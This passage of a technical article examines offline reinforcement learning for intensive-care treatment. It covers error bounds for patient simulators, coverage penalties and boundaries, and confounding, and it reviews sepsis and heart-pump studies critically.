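where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Suppose the simulator gives a patient a 70% chance of being stable four hours later, a 20% chance of being worse and a 10% chance of being dead, and the true chances are 65%, 22% and 13%. The differences are 5, 2 and 3 percentage points, so the distance is half of 10 points, or 0.05. If each next state has a value between 0 and 1, such as the patient's chance of surviving from there, the predicted average of those values is also off by at most 0.05.

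Now suppose that the error is at most ε at every step the policy visits, that a stay lasts H steps and that the return lies between 0 and 1. Imagine patients who spend the first k steps of their stay in the simulator and the rest in reality, and let M_k be their expected return. M₀ is then the policy's true value J(π), and M_H is its simulated value Ĵ(π). Raising k by one moves a single step from reality into the simulator. Patients arrive at that step in the same way as before, and everything after it still happens in reality, so only the odds of the next state change. The expected return therefore changes by at most ε. Getting from M₀ to M_H takes H such moves, which gives

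|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H × ε.

Every step before the moved one takes place in the simulator, so the error only has to be small in states the policy reaches in the simulator. Researchers can list those states and check how well the records cover them.

The real gap can come close to this limit. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that it omits a 1% risk of death at every step. It predicts that everyone survives 18 steps, but only 83% (0.99¹⁸) do. The gap is 17 percentage points, and the limit is 18. Errors usually go in both directions and partly cancel, so the prediction would probably be much more accurate for a policy chosen without looking at its simulated score. But a learner picks the policy with the highest simulated score, which favours policies whose scores are inflated by errors.

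Here is what the limit means for a policy with a simulated survival rate of 88% over 18 four-hour steps, or three days:

| Error per step (ε) | Largest possible gap | Lowest possible true survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.018 | 86% |
| 0.005 | 0.09 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0% |

An error of 0.01 at each step can produce a gap of 18 points, which is wider than many of the survival gains that researchers claim. If stays vary in length, H becomes the average number of simulated steps. The best policy in ICU-Sepsis achieves 88% survival with stays that average 11 steps. With the same error at each step, its true survival rate could be as low as 77%, the same as that of the real patients in the data.

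Reducing the error in an estimated probability to even 0.01 takes a lot of data. Suppose a treatment has two possible results, and the worse one happens 20% of the time. Estimating that percentage with a standard error of one percentage point takes 1,600 patients in the same state and on the same treatment. The AI Clinician's data had an average of about 12 decisions for each combination of state and treatment.

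### How a penalty turns the simulated score into a lower bound

The proof also works when the error differs from step to step. Adding up the separate errors gives

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − E[Σ e(s_t, a_t)],

where the average runs over simulated stays. Nobody knows e, because nobody knows the true probabilities. But suppose researchers have a penalty u that is at least as large as e at every step. Putting u in place of e can only lower the right-hand side, so

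J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − E[Σ u(s_t, a_t)].

The right-hand side is the penalised score that the learner maximises. On average, the policy will do at least this well with real patients. Yu and colleagues' proof for MOPO uses the same idea with discounted rewards.

Suppose one policy has a simulated survival rate of 95% and penalties that add up to 0.20 per stay, and another has 85% and penalties of 0.03. A pessimistic learner subtracts the penalties and picks the second policy, because it is certain to save at least 82% of patients, while the first is certain to save only 75%. The first policy might still be better, so the learner risks missing the better policy in exchange for a higher guaranteed survival rate.

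A second result explains why this keeps a policy from doing much worse than doctors. Let U be the total penalty that the clinicians' own policy incurs in an average simulated stay. The simulator may understate the clinicians' survival rate by up to U, and the penalty subtracts another U, so their penalised score is at most 2U below their true survival rate. The learner chooses a policy whose penalised score is at least as high as the clinicians', and that policy's true survival rate is at least as high as its penalised score. If 77% of patients survive under the clinicians and U is 0.02, at least 73% will survive under the new policy. U should be small because the records consist of the clinicians' own decisions. Tumay and colleagues prove a version of this result for their heart-pump method, with the same factor of two, and call it the price of conservativeness.

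A fixed boundary gives a similar guarantee. If the error is at most ε per step inside the region, and a simulated stay of H steps leaves the region with probability at most β, the gap is at most Hε + β. With ε = 0.001, H = 18 and β = 0.05, this bound is about 7 percentage points, 5 of which come from stays that leave the region.

### The assumption behind the proof

Everything above depends on the simulator's error being small wherever coverage is high. Tumay and colleagues write this down as an explicit assumption:

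error(s, a) ≤ C × u₊(s, a) + ε_approx.

Here u₊ is the amount by which the log density of the records falls short of the threshold. It is zero where the records are dense and grows as they become sparser. C is a constant, and ε_approx is an error that remains however dense the records are. The resulting lower bound is weaker than the simple one because ε_approx accumulates over the steps of a stay.

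Their method also weakens the bound by giving the learner a bonus, as well as no penalty, where the data are densest. The bonus draws the policy towards typical patients and treatments, but it raises the score above what the simulator predicts, so the theorem must subtract it.

A formula cannot make the assumption true. Confounding, for example, can make the simulator wrong about a treatment that thousands of patients received.

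Yan and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as records accumulate, provided that similar patients respond to similar treatments in similar ways. How fast it shrinks depends on the number of variables. With their 13 state variables and two treatments, and moderate smoothness, the error limit shrinks no faster than N^(−1/30), where N is the number of records. Halving it would take at least 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as many records.

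*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, an image-generation technique that learns the odds of each next state, but its guarantee for the resulting treatment values has the same exponent when all the data count towards N. The paper also proves that no method can beat N^(−1/17) in the worst case for this number of variables, so halving the error would still take about 131,000 times as much data. Part of the guarantee also requires a limit on how much more often a policy may visit a combination than that combination appears in the records, which is a coverage requirement. Real patients are probably easier to predict than the worst case, but nobody can use these formulas to certify a sepsis simulator trained on one hospital's records.

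Yan and colleagues' preprint gives a formula for the number of records needed to keep the learned boundary within the covered region, but the formula probably contains a misplaced square. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01 between the share of records that the boundary leaves out and the share that researchers tolerate, it gives 13 records, which is implausibly few for 15 variables. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool for such counts, squares the margin instead of the number of records and gives about 15,000. Even that figure assumes that successive steps of one patient's stay are independent.

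### Removing the boundary from a sepsis policy

Because the proof cannot establish that a particular simulator is reliable, the case for staying close to the records depends heavily on experiments. The most direct experiment is Yan and colleagues' test of Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL), the method they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They trained several algorithms with and without a boundary around the data.

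The experiments used 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, divided into 4-hour steps from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The policy could set any dose of fluid and vasopressor instead of choosing from fixed levels. The reward at each step was 1 divided by the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure from 0 to 24. A nearest-neighbour model served as the simulator.

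In one version, Yan and colleagues gave a large negative reward for any decision beyond the boundary. The full version used an algorithm that maximises reward under separate caps, and it added two medical limits, oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. Because these limits apply to averages, individual patients can still fall below them.

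| Policy | Boundary | Mean reward | Agreement with clinicians | Simulated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 73.49 | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | No | 93.26 | 79% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning | Yes | 110.32 | 91% | 5.53% |
| Trained in simulator | No | 7.36 | About 0% | Not available |
| Trained in simulator | Yes | 112.34 | 57% | 2.32% |
| Trained in simulator, with medical limits | No | 7.70 | About 0% | Not available |
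| Trained in simulator, with medical limits | Yes | 110.97 | 55% | 1.38% |

The boundary raised the reward of the simulator-trained policies about fifteenfold. The result held across five repetitions, in which the policies without a boundary scored between 7.0 and 8.3 and those with one scored between 110.5 and 112.3.

The effect is large partly because the unrestricted policies behaved so badly. Clinicians changed the fluid dose by an average of 648 units from one step to the next, presumably millilitres. Without the boundary, the policy with no medical limits changed it by 167,000, which would be 167 litres. Any doctor would reject such a dose, and a simple ceiling on fluids would have ruled it out without measuring coverage. Yan and colleagues did not compare against a policy with a simple ceiling, so it is hard to tell how much the more elaborate boundary added.

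These policies scored far worse than the clinicians, which is a little puzzling because a learner that exploits a simulator's errors should score well in that simulator. Training seems to have broken down instead, plausibly because a nearest-neighbour model finds much the same past patients for a dose of 100 litres as for one of 90, so a learner that has strayed that far gets no signal to return to smaller doses. The experiment is good evidence that a boundary can keep training stable when doses have no upper limit, but weaker evidence that a boundary stops a policy from looking good in simulation and then harming patients.

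The medical limits had mixed effects. With both the limits and the boundary, 49.8% fewer simulated states had low oxygen than under the clinicians, and 19.6% fewer had low urine output. The boundary alone reduced low urine output by almost as much, 19.0%. Yan and colleagues also credit the limits with reducing unsafe states when they removed the boundary. But the policy without the boundary changed the fluid dose by 49 litres between steps, which no patient could survive. If simulated oxygen levels improve under such treatment, the simulator is unreliable for extreme doses.

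### What the 78% lower mortality estimate means

The abstract of Yan and colleagues' conference paper reports a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with clinicians, from 6.32% to 1.38% in the table. The lower figure is an estimate for treatments that no patient received.

According to the preprint's appendix, Yan and colleagues started a simulation from each test patient's first recorded state. The policy chose the treatments, and a nearest-neighbour model predicted each next state. They counted a death if the simulated patient reached a state marked as dead before the run ended. They had trained the policy in the same kind of model. One passage in the appendix describes the model as learning from the training data, while another describes it as learning from the complete dataset. If the scoring model used the complete dataset, its data included the test patients.

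The 78% therefore means that about five fewer simulated patients in every hundred died in a simulator built from the same records as the training environment. This test cannot reveal errors that the two simulators share. The bound above guarantees any real reduction in deaths only if the simulator's error stays below about 0.0027 at each of 18 steps.

The choice of state variables gives reason to doubt that the simulator is that accurate. Yan and colleagues selected most of the 13 variables by their correlation with the SOFA score, and the list omits blood pressure, heart rate and lactate. Doctors give vasopressors mainly to raise blood pressure, but this policy chooses the dose without blood pressure as an input. The SOFA score is also normally calculated partly from blood pressure and platelets, and neither is in the state, so a simulated patient's score can only be approximate.

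The reward is also a poor measure of survival. A fall in the SOFA score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward for a step, while a fall from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.01. A policy can gain far more by making mildly ill patients slightly better than by helping the sickest. The totals in the table must also involve rescaling or a special value for a SOFA score of zero, because 20 steps at a score of 1 add up to only 20.

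This mismatch appeared in conservative Q-learning, where adding the boundary raised mean reward from 93.26 to 110.32 but also raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%. The same happened with a variant of the algorithm, whose estimated mortality rose from 4.81% to 5.17%. Whether the boundary helped these policies depends on which of the two measures one trusts. The often-quoted 51% increase in reward for the full method (from 73.49 to 110.97) doesn't show whether survival improved either.

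### A penalty based on density for heart-pump patients

Tumay and colleagues' study lets us compare different penalties. Their patients had cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood to supply the organs. Historically, 50% to 80% of such patients have died. Doctors wean patients from the heart pump in steps, watching for signs of trouble after each. The manufacturer suggests going down two levels at a time.

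The method is called Clinically-aware OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization (CORMPO). The learner chooses a pump level every hour. Its reward depends on blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength. Jumps of more than two levels reduce the reward, and lowering the level while the patient is stable increases it. CORMPO then subtracts the penalty for poor coverage from this reward.

Tumay and colleagues split the patients into 65% for training, 15% for tuning and 20% for testing. To score the policies, they built a transformer-based simulator, which they call a digital twin. It predicts the next hour from the previous one and a chosen pump level. They ran each policy and the clinicians' recorded choices for 1,000 simulated periods of six hours. They repeated the tests of the learned policies with five random starts.

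| Policy | Physiological reward | Abrupt changes (lower is smoother) | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Copy of the clinicians | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| Simulator, no penalty | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| MOPO | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| Supported value regularisation | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

Supported value regularisation lowers the estimated value of treatments outside the recorded behaviour. It came closest to CORMPO on the physiological reward, but the results varied widely between runs. If the published spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, the gap between the two methods is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

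The comparison with the unpenalised method is the most relevant to whether staying near the records helps. MOPO's penalty did not improve results, and its average reward was slightly lower than without a penalty. Tumay and colleagues attribute this to patients' natural variability, which MOPO also penalises. CORMPO, which uses a density penalty, earned a much higher reward, but it also has a bonus for typical decisions and a reward tailored to weaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

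The best policy also depends on how much weaning matters. The program that copied clinicians had twice CORMPO's weaning score but by far the lowest physiological reward. A policy can keep blood pressure up by leaving the pump at a high level, but patients cannot stay on the pump indefinitely. The researchers wrote the definitions of stability and successful weaning from the device's guidance, and intensive-care doctors had not yet reviewed them.

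In a second experiment, Tumay and colleagues trained an expert policy inside the digital twin and used it to generate 5,000 artificial six-hour stays. They trained the other methods on those stays alone and scored them in the twin. This avoids some of the uncertainty about the simulator because the twin is the true environment by definition, so a score measures how well a method learns from limited records. CORMPO scored 1.224, compared with 1.108 for the method without a penalty and 1.059 for MOPO.

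When Tumay and colleagues added random noise to 80% of the recorded steps, CORMPO's score hardly changed, while the unpenalised method's score fell by 4% and MOPO's by 11%. This supports their explanation of MOPO's weakness, since noise should mislead a penalty that cannot distinguish it from missing data. The result does not show whether the twin resembles real patients.

### A simulator without a penalty or boundary

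In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) try to stay close to the records through the training schedule rather than a coverage penalty or a boundary. Their simulator compresses a patient's history into a short list of numbers and predicts how that list will change. Its inputs include which measurements are missing and how long ago each was last taken, so the researchers do not have to fill the gaps first.

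Xu and colleagues train the policy in two phases. The first is meant to ground the policy in clinical practice, and the learner works through up to 50 steps of a recorded stay followed by 10 simulated steps. The second is meant to let the policy explore, and the learner trains only on simulated runs of 15 steps that branch off from the patient states.

medDreamer was tested on 21,233 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and 21,595 ventilated patients from eICU. The sepsis policy chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and the ventilator policy among 18 combinations of pressure, oxygen and breath size. The comparison included methods without a simulator, such as conservative Q-learning, and the general-purpose program Dreamer, on which medDreamer's design is based.

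Xu and colleagues scored the policies mainly by weighting past stays by how likely the new policy would be to choose the recorded treatments. On two such scores for sepsis, medDreamer got 0.27 and 0.19, Dreamer 0.20 and 0.13, and the clinicians 0.14 and 0.09. On a third score, conservative Q-learning scored higher than medDreamer (10.42 versus 9.25).

They also estimated mortality by relating death rates to predicted return under the clinicians' treatment, then reading off the death rate at the new policy's average return. For ventilated patients, estimated mortality fell from 18.27% to 12.44%. For sepsis, the text gives a fall of 11.19 percentage points, but the results table shows 9.19, from 23.44% to 14.25%. The table also gives a 95% confidence interval of 14.6% to 17.5% for medDreamer's sepsis estimate, which puts the estimate outside its own interval. The interval for conservative Q-learning,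 19.38% to 19.39%, clearly leaves out most of the uncertainty, because sampling variation alone would make it about one percentage point wide with 21,233 patients.

Xu and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Training with only the first phase lowered the two sepsis scores from 0.27 and 0.19 to 0.19 and 0.14. Training with only the second phase gave the same scores as the full method, so the first phase, which was meant to keep the policy close to clinical practice, made no measurable difference to these scores.

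The length of the simulated runs in the first phase mattered more. Runs of five or ten steps scored 0.26 or 0.27 on the first measure, while runs of 30 steps scored 0.22 and runs of 50 scored 0.24. Shorter runs did better, as expected if errors build up with each step, but the slight recovery at 50 steps suggests that chance also played a part.

Yan and colleagues' unrestricted policies failed completely, but medDreamer still worked without a penalty, most likely because its choices were already limited. It could select only from fixed dose levels based on what clinicians had given, so it could never recommend 167 litres of fluid. Its simulated runs were also short. These limits rule out absurd doses, but they do not stop the policy from choosing a familiar dose for a patient who would never normally receive it.

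## How the method fails where records are thin or misleading

When doctors avoid giving a common dose to a certain kind of patient, they usually have a good reason. But the records then do not show what the dose would have done, so a program that learns from them cannot discover the reason.

### Patients missing from the records

Suppose 1,000 patients have falling blood pressure. Doctors give 990 of them a vasopressor within the hour, and 750 of those survive. They withhold it from the other ten, whom they expect to recover unaided, and nine survive. The records show 90% survival without the drug and 76% with it. But the records include no patients who kept getting worse without treatment, because doctors stepped in whenever that began to happen, and those are the cases that would show why treatment is needed.

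The policy Gottesman and colleagues reported, which gave the sickest patients minimal treatment, came from records of this kind. Riachi and colleagues describe an earlier sepsis study with the same result. The reward in that study contributed because it fell when a patient had a high organ-failure score, which made aggressive treatment of such patients look even worse. The warning sign is a recommended dose that falls as patients get sicker. Researchers can look for it by plotting dose against severity for both the policy and the clinicians.

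Researchers can also create gaps when they select patients. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* trained a steroid policy on 3,070 MIMIC-IV patients in 24-hour steps. It excluded patients with fewer than three daily observations, which removed anyone who died in the first two days, and patients with no record of receiving a steroid. A patient who received no steroid on the first day was therefore included only if they received one at another time, which usually meant surviving until then. These exclusions make waiting look safer than it was. The learned policy recommended steroids for fewer patients than clinicians treated on every day of the stay, and the exclusions could account for some of the difference.

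Records are similarly thin for rare diseases and for groups a hospital seldom admits, and a new drug has no records at all. Angiotensin II, a vasopressor that US regulators approved in 2017, cannot appear in MIMIC-III, which ends in 2012. A simulator that converts every vasopressor into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine would still return a prediction for angiotensin II, based entirely on patients who received other drugs.

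Leaving treatments out of a program's options can also distort its policy. When Gottesman and colleagues had a program decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The program had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

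Changing the type of model does not fill gaps in the patient data. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), which sorts patients into fixed groups, notes that neural networks are also unlikely to perform well on outlier patients, for whom data are sparse. The safest response is to identify these patients and leave their treatment to clinicians.

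### Moving a policy to another hospital

A new hospital may admit different patients or treat them differently, and its patients may respond differently to treatment. In a rare test of such a move, the steroid study applied its finished policy to 372 eICU patients without retraining it. These patients had a median organ-failure score of 9, compared with 6 in MIMIC-IV, yet fewer of them died (32% against 39%). Either care differed between the hospitals or the score missed something important.

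| Patients receiving a steroid on day one | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 63% | 47% |
| Learned policy | 55% | 22% |

The policy's disagreement with clinicians grew from 7 percentage points in the familiar database to 25 in the new one. A jump this large is a reason to investigate the policy before anyone relies on it, though it does not prove that the policy was wrong.

The researchers also drew a two-dimensional map of patients' conditions, on which the two databases largely overlapped. They acknowledge that this overlap cannot prove that the policy transfers. The map compares only patients' conditions, so two hospitals could look identical on it even if the same dose led to different results in each.

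The study estimated that the policy still did better than the eICU clinicians, with an average return of 1.82 against 1.71. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rewards the study describes. Survival earns 1 and death earns −1, which averages about 0.35 at 32% mortality. Smaller daily rewards could add at most 0.15 a day, or 1.05 over a week. The clinicians' average should therefore be no higher than about 1.4, so either the researchers applied the rewards differently or the estimates are too high.

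Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) warn in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* that neither pooling data from several hospitals nor moving the best policy from one hospital to another guarantees reliable decisions at the new site, because patients there may respond differently. Researchers have to argue which responses stay the same across sites, and the records alone are not enough to establish this.

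### How a policy finds a false recovery

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, traced a learned policy's mistake in a simulation of sepsis whose rules they knew. Each patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. The treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. A patient goes home when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies if three signs are abnormal at once. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

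Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 stays in which artificial doctors, who knew everything about their patients, chose the best treatment 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. They then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, built a simulator by counting the transitions in them, and calculated the best policy in that simulator.

An example with invented numbers shows how the policy went wrong. Suppose 100 patients reach a point where heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen are all normal. Glucose is normal in 85 of them and abnormal in 15. The doctors stop treating the 85, who all go home. They continue treating 14 of the other 15. The last patient's treatment is stopped by a random choice, and that patient does not go home. Without the glucose readings, the records show that 85 of 86 patients (99%) went home after treatment stopped.

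The learner learns to stop treatment whenever the three visible signs are normal. It also raises the value of every earlier treatment that leads to this point. Of 100 new patients treated this way, 85 go home and 15 remain with abnormal glucose. Their visible signs are still normal at the next step, so the policy again gives them no treatment, while in the simulator nearly all of them have already left. These patients die if two more signs become abnormal.

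A penalty for rare choices would not have prevented this, since the decision to stop appears in the records of 86 patients. Oberst and Sontag had made the simulator treat every unrecorded choice as fatal, and they confirmed that the policy never made one. Two standard estimates still put the policy ahead of the doctors, but it did worse than the doctors when Oberst and Sontag ran it on new patients in the true environment.

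The researchers found the mistake by looking at individual patients. For each recorded stay, they simulated what would have happened under the new policy, then picked out the 10% in which the patient had died but the simulator predicted discharge. In one of these stays, the policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, which a doctor with the full chart would notice immediately. This check works only if the missing information is somewhere in the chart. It also requires an assumption that data cannot test about how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment.

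Other signs of failure are easier to spot. In *Sepsis World Model*, Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019) trained policies in a neural simulator of sepsis with separate parts for the patient's next state, the end of the stay and the outcome. When the policy was rewarded only for survival, it chose almost the same dose every time, and its simulated stays were very short. Kiani and colleagues suspect that the simulator had overfitted to a few treatments that happened to have good outcomes.

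Adding a penalty for strong doses to the reward did not make the choices more varied. Rewarding improvements in lactate and the organ-failure score made the doses more realistic, but the stays remained too short, probably because of the part of the simulator that ends them. That part was 97% accurate, but if stays last 13 steps, a model that always predicts that the stay will continue is 92% accurate.

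An impossible score is another sign. Gottesman and colleagues gave 100 points for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95 and stays of about 13 steps. With 21% of patients dying, the clinicians' value is roughly

0.95¹³ × (79 − 21) ≈ 30.

If nobody died, the value would be about 51, but the simulator gave the learned policy a value of around 70. To reach that, every patient would have to survive and leave after about seven steps. Converting a score back into deaths and days in hospital takes a minute and can expose an error that is hard to see in the score.

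### When untested treatments get an average effect

ICU-Sepsis gives each excluded dose the average effect of the permitted doses, which makes sense for comparing learning algorithms but would be dangerous in a simulator used to choose treatments. Suppose a policy picks an excluded dose at 5% of steps, and each such dose kills one in ten patients who receive it. Over a stay of 13 steps, about half of the patients would receive at least one excluded dose, and about 6% of all patients would die from one. The simulator would show none of these deaths because it treats every excluded dose as an average permitted one.

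Grouping doses into levels can have the same effect. Suppose 100 patients received the top fluid level. Of these, 95 received about two litres, and 76 of them survived. The other five received six litres, and two survived. The simulator predicts 78% survival for the whole level. If a policy recommends the top level and someone reads this as six litres, survival would be nearer 40% based on these records, although five patients are too few to be sure.

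Researchers cannot detect this problem from the predicted outcomes, so they have to count how often the simulator substitutes one treatment for another and report the count next to the survival rate. They can also repeat the test with every excluded dose scored as fatal. If the policy's score falls sharply, the policy was relying on the substitution. Scoring these doses as fatal is itself an assumption and will sometimes rule out a good treatment, but it does not make a dangerous dose look safe.

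### Confounding when every choice is well covered

The most troublesome errors occur where records are plentiful. Suppose a hospital treats 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients but doesn't record how ill each one is. Doctors can see the difference, and they give a drug to 80 of the severely ill patients and 20 of the mildly ill ones.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 48 of 80 survive (60%) | 8 of 20 survive (40%) |
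| Mild | 19 of 20 survive (95%) | 72 of 80 survive (90%) |
| All, as recorded | 67 of 100 survive (67%) | 80 of 100 survive (80%) |

The drug helps both groups, but the bottom row makes it look harmful because most of the patients who received it were severely ill. A policy trained on the bottom row gives nobody the drug. The simulator predicts that 80% of patients would survive under this policy, but only 65% would. Under the doctors' decisions, 73.5% survived, and 77.5% would have survived if everyone had received the drug.

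Coverage measures cannot detect this error. Each choice has data from 100 patients, so a penalty based on patient counts lowers both scores equally. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats the two problems as needing separate remedies, with caution for gaps in the data and causal adjustment for confounding.

The estimate of the clinicians' behaviour is also wrong. From the records, every patient appears to have had a 50% chance of receiving the drug, when the chance was 80% for severely ill patients and 20% for mildly ill ones. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* points out that its own model of clinicians fails in this way if the clinicians have information about a patient that the program lacks. If doctors seem to treat patients with identical records at random, they are probably responding to something outside the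 data.

No test on these records can prove that confounding is present or absent. A result that contradicts randomised trials strongly suggests confounding. An estimated effect that keeps shifting towards benefit as researchers adjust for more measures of severity also strongly suggests it, because adjusting for further measures might shift the estimate more.

### Asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be

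Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on how much a hidden factor could have influenced treatment and calculates the range of results compatible with that limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting the estimate if the range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide.

A common version sets a limit, Λ, on how much the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of treatment. In the drug example, the odds of treatment appear even for everyone in the records. Each of the 100 treated patients would then stand for two of the 200 patients in the hospital, one treated and one untreated. Under the limit, a treated patient could stand for as few as 1 + 1/Λ patients or as many as 1 + Λ.

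With Λ at 1.5, each of the 33 deaths among treated patients stands for between 1.67 and 2.5 deaths. Treating everyone would therefore lead to between 55 and 82.5 deaths in 200, or a survival rate between 59% and 73%. The same calculation for untreated patients, and for other limits, gives these ranges:

| Assumed limit Λ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
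| 1 (no hidden factor) | 67% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 59–73% | 75–83% |
| 2 | 51–75% | 70–85% |
| 4 | 42–79% | 50–88% |

The true odds were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so the correct limit is 4. Only the ranges in the last row include the true survival rates of 77.5% and 65%, and they are too wide to guide treatment. A researcher who assumed a limit of 1.5 would confidently withhold a helpful drug, because the ranges don't begin to overlap until 1.65.

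The analysis adds no information about patients, since every row uses the same 200 records. It usefully shows how much the conclusion depends on an assumption, but somebody still has to choose the limit. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calls this choice an unresolved issue that may require knowledge of the field. One approach it uses is to measure how strongly the recorded variables influence treatment and take that as a guide to the hidden variable's influence. In the example, the unrecorded variable mattered most to the doctors, so this approach would probably have set the limit too low.

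Hidden factors are a much bigger problem when decisions are repeated. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, one group of researchers studied sepsis care and a trial in autistic children using a closely related limit. Their conclusions held at a limit above 5 when a hidden factor could affect only one decision, but the results became uninformative at about 1.5 when it could affect every decision. This is partly because distortions can multiply. Over 13 steps, a factor of 1.5 compounds to about 195.

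The survey also describes an analysis of MIMIC-III in which a limit between 1.4 and 2.5 moved the recommended sepsis treatment away from fluids and towards vasopressors. The survey notes that this change agrees with earlier clinical evidence. The change also shows that the choice between two major treatments can depend on how much hidden influence the researcher assumes.

Extra variables can sometimes narrow the range. A proxy is a recorded measurement that reflects the hidden factor, as lactate might reflect severity. An instrument is something that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment, such as the habits of the doctor on duty. Liao and colleagues combine both with data from several sites and then choose policies pessimistically. These variables help only if further assumptions hold, for example that the doctors who favour the drug are no more skilled than the others.

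### When caution repeats past practice

A program can avoid many of these errors by departing from the clinicians only when the evidence is strong. Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, build this rule into training. Their program draws many possible simulators, all compatible with the records, and calculates in each whether its preferred treatment beats the clinicians' usual one. It switches only if

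P(the new treatment is no better | the records) < α,

where the user sets α. Otherwise it keeps to the usual treatment.

In the earlier three-treatment example, 340 of 400 patients survived on treatment A and 90 of 100 on treatment B. There is about an 8% chance that B is no better than A. If A is the usual treatment, the program switches to B when α is 0.1 but stays with A when α is 0.05 or 0.01. For the program to switch at 0.01 with the same survival rates, B would need about 630 patients instead of 100. Doctors may find α easier to set than most penalties because it is the chance of error they are willing to accept.

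Sonabend-W and colleagues tried the method on 12,991 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, each divided into ten 4-hour steps. The resulting policy hardly deviated from what the clinicians did. Policies from several methods that ignored uncertainty did worse by the study's own estimates. The researchers concluded that the data did not allow any improvement on the clinicians.

This does not mean the clinicians gave the best possible care. The study sorted patients into 1,000 states with 25 possible doses and used 80% of the stays for training, which leaves about four records for each combination. With so few records, even a much better dose would often fail the test. The method also cannot correct for confounding. In the drug example, it would count the hidden difference in severity as evidence against the drug, and with enough patients the statistical uncertainty in that result would almost disappear.

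Caution can also preserve unequal care. Liu and colleagues note that recorded events reflect access to care, how closely staff monitored a patient and clinicians' behaviour, as well as the disease. Suppose early treatment raises survival from 85% to 90% for all patients, but a smaller group has rarely received it early. A learner applies the penalty from the three-treatment example, 0.5/√n for n patients.

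| Group | Treatment | Patients | Survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Early | 400 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Larger | Late | 600 | 85% | 0.83 |
| Smaller | Early | 10 | 90% | 0.74 |
| Smaller | Late | 190 | 85% | 0.81 |

The policy recommends early treatment for the larger group and late treatment for the smaller one. Past delays left few records of early treatment in the smaller group, so the penalty on rarely recorded treatments leads the policy to recommend further delay. Combining the two groups' records would remove the difference, but this assumes that both groups respond to treatment in the same way. Researchers can detect the problem by comparing recommendations for patients who have the same condition but belong to different groups.

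A policy that stays close to the records may also copy decisions that had nothing to do with finding the best treatment. When a patient is dying, doctors and relatives may agree to stop active treatment and keep the patient comfortable. Liao and colleagues warn that a policy trained without adequate adjustment may reproduce these withdrawals and give unsafe recommendations. Withdrawing treatment can be disastrous for a patient who has the same vital signs but wants to live and could recover. Researchers can remove much of this risk by ending each patient's record at the decision to withdraw treatment, if the hospital recorded it.

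### Joining parts of different patients' stays

In *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) try to get more from a small dataset by making new patient stays out of old ones. They divide stays into those with good and bad results. Their program looks for a moment when a patient from each group was in a similar condition, then joins the start of the bad stay to the end of the good one. If it finds no close match, it can generate a short series of intermediate states to connect the two. They then add the artificial stays to the real ones in the training data.

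Shin and colleagues tested the method on EpiCare, a set of eight simulated diseases, using conservative Q-learning to train the policies.

| Average score on EpiCare | 131,072 stays per disease | 1,024 stays per disease |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 54.4 | 15.8 |
| With stitched stays | 57.9 | 35.6 |
| With stitching and generated connections | 58.1 | 40.1 |

Joining pieces of recorded stays produced a small gain when data were plentiful and a very large one when they were scarce. Generating whole stays from scratch with a generative adversarial network, a standard method, lowered the score in both settings. This is good evidence that joining recorded pieces can help a learner make better use of limited data, at least in a simulated disease where patients who look alike respond alike.

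The risk for real patients lies at the join. The program compares patients by cosine similarity,

sim(s, s′) = (s · s′) / (‖s‖ ‖s′‖),

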